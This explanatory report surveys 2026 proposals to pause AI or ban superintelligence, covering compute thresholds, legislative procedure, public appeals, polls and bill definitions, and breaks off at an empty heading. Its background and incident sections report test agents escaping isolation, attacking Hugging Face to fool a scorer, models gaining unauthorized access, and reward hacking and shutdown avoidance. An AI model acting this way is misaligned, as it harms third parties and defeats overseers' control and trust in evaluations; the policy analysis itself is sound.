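# Proposed Laws to Pause AI Development or Ban Superintelligence

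## Background on pauses, bans and how bills become law

Proposals to pause AI development or ban superintelligence include bills, draft treaties and public appeals. They all aim to stop companies from building AI systems beyond some level of capability, whether temporarily, permanently, or only if a stated danger appears. Superintelligence (also called artificial superintelligence, or ASI) means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea of a halt drew wide attention in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause, and a 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill.

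### Why laws count compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A company makes one by training a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. First, the network predicts text piece by piece, and the training software adjusts the numbers after each batch to reduce the errors. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they often find out what a model can do only by testing it.

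All of this is arithmetic, and the amount of it is called compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Compute is easier to regulate than ideas or data, which spread easily, because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for a global "pause button", recommends compute thresholds because compute is measurable and every frontier model needs it. The paper acknowledges that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk. A threshold also leaves most of the industry unaffected. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year.

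Two thresholds have served as models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives them as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. Developers who crossed either threshold took on extra duties, such as reporting, but could still train their models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the American order also required cloud companies to report on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, if their networking was fast enough. At full speed, a cluster performing 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

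A law that halts training above a compute threshold would share the known weaknesses of such thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many more models than its drafters intended. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so a dangerous model may one day fall below the threshold. No existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute a developer reports. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that developers may become able to spread a frontier-scale run over scattered hardware instead of using one conspicuous data center, and recommends that owners register clusters above a certain size. Developers can also get frontier performance from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer,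 which uses more compute during inference, when the finished model runs. Every threshold surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) counts only training compute.

### Superintelligence and the fear of losing control

People use the word superintelligence loosely. Forkast, citing the journal *Science*, reports that experts have reached no consensus on what it means. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders called it "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. His wording makes loss of control part of the definition, whereas the ordinary sense leaves open whether people could control such a system.

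The case for fearing such a system starts with training, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and that may not be what the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an old example, a game-playing agent learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Engineers notice and fix this in a weak system. A more capable system with a misdirected goal would have a reason to avoid the fix, since almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody shuts the system down. Human supervision might then fail against a system that plans and hacks better than its supervisors. There could also be little time to notice the problem if AI speeds up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has relayed its chief scientist's view that this prospect calls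 for "extreme caution", and the company favors international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

Much of the disagreement is over whether training and monitoring methods can improve as fast as the models do. According to Axios, skeptics say that talk of doom is a form of hype for the AI industry and that society should focus on the technology's effects on a human scale.

### The incidents of summer 2026

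By late 2026 leading models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by writing code and operating other software without a person directing each step. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its new Astra model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, and the company judged that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Stanford researchers had used AI to create a synthetic virus. According to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during outside evaluations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing error. Sanders's office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when it announced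 the bill.

The most serious of these incidents began with a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI restarted on July 8. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI reduced the agents' safeguards so that it could measure what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave notes for one another on a shared software server, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents using this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers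 share AI models and data. They took control of servers there and copied credentials. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but continued. The attack gained them nothing, because most already had the flag and the real scorer never ran the extra check they were trying to beat. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company disclosed its part on July 21.

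OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It is strong evidence that agents can get around technical barriers in ways nobody instructed, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, since these agents were cheating on an exam rather than seeking power for its own sake. METR also cautioned that it had so much data that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. According to OpenAI, the agents chiefly responsible were using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning effort. This detail deserves more attention from people drafting laws, because reasoning effort is inference compute, which the existing thresholds don't count.

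### Four kinds of halt

A voluntary pause is one that a company imposes on itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It paused again in September after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then completing further security testing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reported that work resumed on October 1. OpenAI chose the scope of both pauses and decided when to end them. No company had quit the AI race, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first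 in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the leading developers had settled on the milder word "pacing".

A moratorium is a halt that the law imposes until a set date or some condition is met. The moratorium in the Sanders-Casar proposal would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

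Under a conditional pause, work continues unless a stated event occurs or a developer fails to meet a stated requirement. Anthropic promised this kind of pause in 2023. It said it would stop scaling up its models, delay releasing new ones, or both, if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. Sanders's office says that no company has taken meaningful steps to honor such promises. Anthropic maintains that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. The effect of a conditional pause depends on who decides whether the trigger has occurred. A law could give that decision to a regulator instead of the company.

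A prohibition, or ban, has no end date. Sobel's bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", as quoted in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). One bill can combine several kinds of halt. For example, the Sanders-Casar proposal would ban superintelligence permanently and put a moratorium on advanced AI below that level.

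### From announcement to law in the US Congress

Members of Congress often announce a bill before formally introducing it. An announcement has no legal effect and doesn't require a bill text, but news reports often fail to distinguish it from an introduction. On September 3, 2026, Sanders's office described the superintelligence ban as "forthcoming legislation", and Axios noted that the full text was not yet out. The same day, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk both reported that the bill had been introduced. On September 23, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that lawmakers had unveiled the legislation that day.

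A bill's first official step is introduction, which requires no one's approval. A representative files the text electronically or drops it into a wooden box on the House floor, and a senator hands it to the clerks. The bill receives a number, beginning with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate, and goes to the committee that handles its subject. Most bills get no further, because committees receive far more than they can consider and the chair picks which to take up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. The chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses argue for and against the proposal. A markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber, is a stronger sign of progress than a hearing, because committees rarely hold one unless they expect the bill to win that vote.

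A bill that clears committee is not guaranteed a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely choose which bills get one. Most bills go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Others need only a simple majority, on terms the leadership shapes. In the Senate, any member can prolong debate, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. The other chamber must then pass an identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which seldom happens. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends must start again, and the Congress sitting in 2026 ends in early January 2027.

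A proposed pause could also reach a Senate vote without any committee having considered it, because Senate rules mostly let members offer amendments unrelated to the bill under debate. Only the Senate considers treaties, and approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting.

### Private members' bills at Westminster

In the UK, a bill passes through five stages in each House of Parliament. First reading is a formal presentation without debate. At second reading, members debate the principle of the bill and can reject it. They consider amendments at committee stage and again at report stage. Third reading is the last vote before the bill moves to the other House. When both Houses agree on the text, the bill receives Royal Assent and becomes law. Ministers introduce almost all the bills that become law, because the government controls most of the timetable.

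A bill from anyone else is a private member's bill. In the House of Commons the best route is a lottery called the ballot, whose 20 winners get priority for debating time. Sobel used another route, the Ten Minute Rule, on September 8, 2026. It lets a member speak for ten minutes after Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when the chamber is busy, and gives one opponent the same time. Members vote only if somebody objects, so a bill can pass this stage without any sign of how many support it. The member then names a day for second reading, which was November 13 for Sobel's bill, but this secures only a place in a queue. The Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* points out that the text need not be printed until second reading. A bill introduced in Parliament may therefore be little more than a title, while one introduced in Congress is a full draft.

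Most private members' bills fail for lack of debating time. They normally get 13 Fridays in a session, and ballot bills come first on the first seven. Speeches have no time limit, so opponents can talk until the day's business ends. Stopping them takes the votes of 100 members, and few stay in London on a Friday. A bill that the House has not reached by the end of business can still go forward, but only if no member objects. Even after second reading, a bill that involves new public spending needs a money resolution, which only the government can propose. This would affect any ban that relied on a new regulator.

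The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* counts 2,516 such bills between 2010 and 2024. Of these, 698 had a second reading debate scheduled and 110 became law, only five of them Ten Minute Rule bills. Members rarely vote these bills down. In the Parliament that ended in 2024, only one faced a vote at second reading. The failure of such a bill is therefore poor evidence that members oppose what it proposes.

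Many sponsors know their bills are unlikely to pass and introduce them for other reasons. Dixon and Griffiths (2024) distinguish "functional" bills, which are meant to become law, from "expressive" ones, which put a cause on record, and find that Westminster's procedures favour the expressive kind. Such a bill can still change the law indirectly. In 2018 one member's objection stopped a private member's bill against upskirting (taking photographs under people's clothes without consent), and the government then introduced its own bill.

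## The public appeals from 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and July 2026, scientists, campaigners and AI company staff issued five widely signed appeals about how AI should advance. Only two called for a halt to development. A 2023 letter asked for a six-month halt, and a 2025 statement asked for one that would last until certain conditions were met.

| Appeal | Addressed to | Request | Duration or condition |
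|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | AI labs, then governments if the labs did not comply | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | No halt |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments | Agree on limits that AI must never cross | Agreement by the end of 2026 |
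| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government | Support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI | No immediate halt |

### The letter of March 2023

The first appeal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, and called on all AI labs to immediately stop training more powerful systems. The signatories based part of their case on OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit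 how fast compute grew. They argued that this point had already come.

The signatories wanted a six-month pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every key developer. If the labs did not agree to one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for advanced AI. For the longer term, the signatories asked governments for dedicated regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and more public money for safety research (Fortune, 2023).

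The threshold was hard to apply. The letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) describe them as "larger" than GPT-4. These are different tests, since a small model can outperform a large one. Outsiders also could not have checked whether a system was larger, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size.

No leading lab announced a pause in the six months after the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5 but was still extending GPT-4 in other ways. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. In July, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

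No government imposed a moratorium either. In July the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, made similar promises in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. None of the commitments was binding or required a company to stop training. Anthropic came closest to a halt that September, when it promised to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Around then, Tegmark said executives had told him privately that they wanted to slow down but felt trapped by competition. If he was right, the request to governments mattered more than the appeal to the labs, which had little chance from the start.

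### Two appeals that asked for less

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the March letter. Signing did not commit them to any particular action, because the statement did not specify what should be done or who should do it.

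The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on September 22, 2025, as world leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong means of enforcement. The organizers gave examples, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons or building systems that can copy themselves without human approval, but left the choice of limits to governments. Red lines forbid particular uses or abilities, so companies could keep building more capable models as long as they stayed within the limits.

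### The *Statement on Superintelligence*

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, is much shorter than the institute's 2023 letter. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". A preamble gives roughly the usual definition of superintelligence and distinguishes it from AI tools, which the organizers say could bring great health and prosperity.

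The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition for lifting the ban had been met, an omission that matters to anyone turning it into law.

The signatories differed widely in profession and politics. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, and so did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. The Future of Life Institute also listed Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Others included the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the actor Stephen Fry and seven former members of Congress from both parties. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the heads of those companies did not.

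The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 signatures on the day of the launch. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, gave 32,214 soon afterwards, and the Center for AI Safety then reported more than 50,000. The institute's newsletter put the number at almost 65,000, and the statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Members of the public could sign, so the total measures the campaign's reach rather than the share of experts who agree.

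The pause proposed in 2023 would have ended after a fixed period, whether or not anyone had made AI safer, while the ban proposed in 2025 would continue until its conditions were met, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence. The 2023 signatories wanted to stop every training run that would produce a model better than the best existing one, which would have disrupted several companies at once. The 2025 statement covers only superintelligence, which nobody had yet built. That probably made it easier to sign, but it is harder to apply because a developer may not know beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence. Mowshowitz interprets the statement to mean that nobody should take an action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Under that interpretation, the ban would also cover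 some systems that turned out not to be superintelligent.

### The critics and the replies

The 2023 letter cited research on language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, who objected that its talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from harm already being done. They pointed to the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies, and wanted rules on transparency and accountability. The letter did mention propaganda and job losses, but a pause on training larger models would have done little about the systems already in use.

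Others doubted that a pause could work. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, argued that only governments could stop every team from training larger models, and that halting a technology they did not understand would be terrible policy. The Future of Life Institute responded to fears of a wider freeze by saying that its request concerned "a very small pool" of developers, and that other research and existing products could continue. This response answers the objection about scope but not Ng's point about enforcement.

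Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction from AI for about two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs instead of a six-month pause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and that studying the dangers of advanced AI with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it is weaker against the letter, whose signatories also wanted to use the pause to develop shared safety rules and outside audits. Those take a long time to set up, however capable the models are.

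The 2025 statement was criticized as too vague to be policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed it as something that felt good to sign but that no government could put into practice. Its defenders largely accept that it isn't a policy. The organizers said they wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and Mowshowitz agreed that this was worth doing even without a concrete short-term proposal. That defense is fair, but it leaves the hard work of definition to lawmakers.

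### What the polls measure

Polls have repeatedly found that most Americans want AI development to slow down. The size of the majority depends on the question asked, and some of the most quoted figures aren't about a pause or a ban.

The best evidence on how question wording affects support comes from April 2023, when several pollsters asked about the six-month pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had asked several versions of a similar question and found 58% to 61% support. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. The gap of seven to ten points could matter in a close political fight, but supporters clearly outnumbered opponents in every version.

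The most direct figure on superintelligence comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned shortly before it released the 2025 statement. In total, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favored the existing fast, lightly regulated development. The 64% figure roughly measures support for the statement's scientific condition, but the phrase "until proven safe" may have raised it, because few people would want to defend the opposite.

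The polls of autumn 2026 asked mostly about speed and worry:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Support for independent safety standards for AI companies stood at 86%.
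- In October a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC asked about the pace of development. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

Together, these findings do not show that a majority wants to ban superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want stricter testing, or may mainly fear losing a job. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about people, himself included, losing their jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity,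 and a ban on superintelligence would not address most such misuse.

Slightly fewer than half of the AP-NORC respondents rated competing with China as highly important. They rated each goal separately, so the result can't show how many would still support a halt if they expected China to continue developing AI.

### Company leaders and staff in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that if companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody had a meaningful way to stop them.

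On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees across the industry who wanted at least the option of slowing down published *Pacing the Frontier*. The full text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, begins with the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories warn that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down together.

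*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list made on the first day, shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter were anonymous. By August 12, the total was 1,376 (Deseret News, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate that the signatories made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google DeepMind's.

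Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but were worried about where the technology was going (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for slowing down, even though he did not know whether one would be needed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it the way experts disagree about AI. Mowshowitz thought the cautious wording was right because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk was or whether it was time to act.

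Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it were as badly misaligned. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

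Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can check its safety practices and its training. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Next, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei expected a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses to be the easiest agreement to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be much harder.

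The other leaders responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but thought the details needed work. People use "pacing" to mean different things. Amodei said that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built, which could include a long halt.

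Amodei also argued that democracies could safely slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. The size of that lead is disputed, so people who accept his argument could still disagree about whether there is time for a pause.

Critics with opposing views questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeals were either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) wanted regulation but did not trust the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the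 public. Both arguments work better as reasons to take the decision about speed away from the companies, since neither shows that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

The White House preferred to let AI companies regulate themselves. Trump objected that a slowdown would help China, and on September 29 he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

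In November, Amodei (2026) proposed binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. The case for a ban depends heavily on whether that claim is true, because if good engineering and a moderate delay are enough, a ban would give up large benefits for little extra safety.

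Some AI company staff support a ban. Betz (2026) reported in *Employees at AI companies back Bernie Sanders bill cracking down on development* that employees at AI companies backed Sanders and Casar's bill when the two unveiled it on September 23. Others want to keep a ban available without calling for one now. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, signed the July letter and wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

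## How the proposals define what is forbidden

People need to be able to know what a criminal law forbids before they act. That is difficult with superintelligence, because nobody has built a system that is agreed to qualify, and politicians and officials now also use the word for ordinary AI. In the week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the label for its general AI work. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last changed on September 30, 2026, covers research, testing and standards. A law that banned "superintelligence" without defining it might apply to no existing system or to nearly all AI.

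The proposals define a forbidden system by how its abilities compare with those of humans, by whether it could overpower a government, or by things that are easier to observe, such as compute or particular skills. The Sanders-Casar bill combines all three approaches.

### Ability compared with humans

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed banning AI systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their coming bill. The ban would also cover systems that people could easily modify to reach that level. A press release from Sanders's office the same day used a different standard, describing superintelligence as surpassing human intelligence. Roll Call explains that "superintelligence" generally means AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence,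 which would equal human reasoning. Because the summary includes systems that "match" human performance, the ban it describes would also cover artificial general intelligence.

The text unveiled on September 23 is narrower than the summary. The Associated Press, which received the text first, reported in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call also uses "exceeds". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The summary never had legal force and the bill, now numbered S. 5493, replaced it, so "exceeds" is the current wording. "Most" would set a higher bar than "a broad range", but this change is less certain because the three reports paraphrase the clause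 instead of quoting it.

Even the narrower wording does not specify which humans to compare a model with. A model could write better legal advice than almost any adult but worse advice than a good lawyer. Somebody also has to decide how to count domains. If mathematics counts as one domain and each trade counts as its own, a model that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at practical work may exceed humans in very few domains.

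Another US Senate bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through federal testing. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarizes bills, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously over the long term, outperform humans across domains and potentially modify itself to get around human control. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* also mentions long autonomous operation. If a system must have all of these properties, as CongressDocket's summary suggests, a highly capable system that only answered questions would not qualify.

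S. 2938 uses its definition to tell the Energy Department which dangers to assess for Congress, and does not ban what it defines. Any imprecision therefore matters much less than it would in a criminal offence, because the likely result is a badly focused report.

### Power to defeat a government

The UK draft defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses to national security, not by how intelligent it is. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the draft with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the armed forces,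 the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI as 'toolkit' developed to support AI projects* attributes a nearly identical definition to the bill that Sobel introduced.

Under this definition, a system that proved theorems better than any mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to national security. A specialized hacking system might be illegal even if it could do nothing else. A system capable of threatening national security would apparently be illegal even if it were obedient, because section 3 concerns only what a system can do.

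The verbs in section 3 describe acts of very different difficulty. Neutralising the armed forces would take extraordinary power, whereas a burglar can circumvent the police by escaping arrest. The section's scope therefore depends mostly on the requirement of serious damage to national security, and a court would have to decide how much damage is serious and how likely it must be.

The Sanders-Casar bill has a similar clause alongside its comparison with humans. According to the September 3 summary, the bill would ban systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. ABC News reports that the later text covers destruction as well as disempowerment. Disempowering humanity is a much higher bar than damaging one country's security, but "undermining" a government is vague enough to include a large disinformation campaign.

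Sobel has also promoted an amendment that would give UK authorities an AI kill switch. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI believes this could become the first legal definition of superintelligence. A system would apparently have to be capable of all three, so some systems that meet section 3 of the draft bill would fall outside the amendment. Evaluators can test whether a model escapes human oversight, but it is hard to see how they could test in a laboratory whether it can upend international stability.

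### Compute thresholds

Compute thresholds avoid most of these questions. Before starting a training run, a developer can calculate how many operations it will need and so know whether a law applies. Stan reports that the Sanders-Casar bill's official summary defines "advanced AI", the category the bill would pause, as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Earlier European and American rules used the same thresholds, but the Sanders-Casar bill would use its threshold to pause development.

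Because the two thresholds differ tenfold, a model trained on 3×10²⁵ operations would fall under the Sanders-Casar pause but not S. 2938. According to CongressDocket, S. 2938 counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the bill by training with integer arithmetic. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but only Congress could approve it.

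The UK draft uses compute to decide whom to monitor, but its ban has no compute threshold. The draft defines compute as the capacity of chips and other equipment designed mainly to speed up AI work.

The US bills use compute to determine which models to pause or test, but none of the three bills treats it as proof of superintelligence. For the permanent ban, Sanders and Casar rely on the definitions of superintelligence and a list of warning signs.

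### Precursor lists

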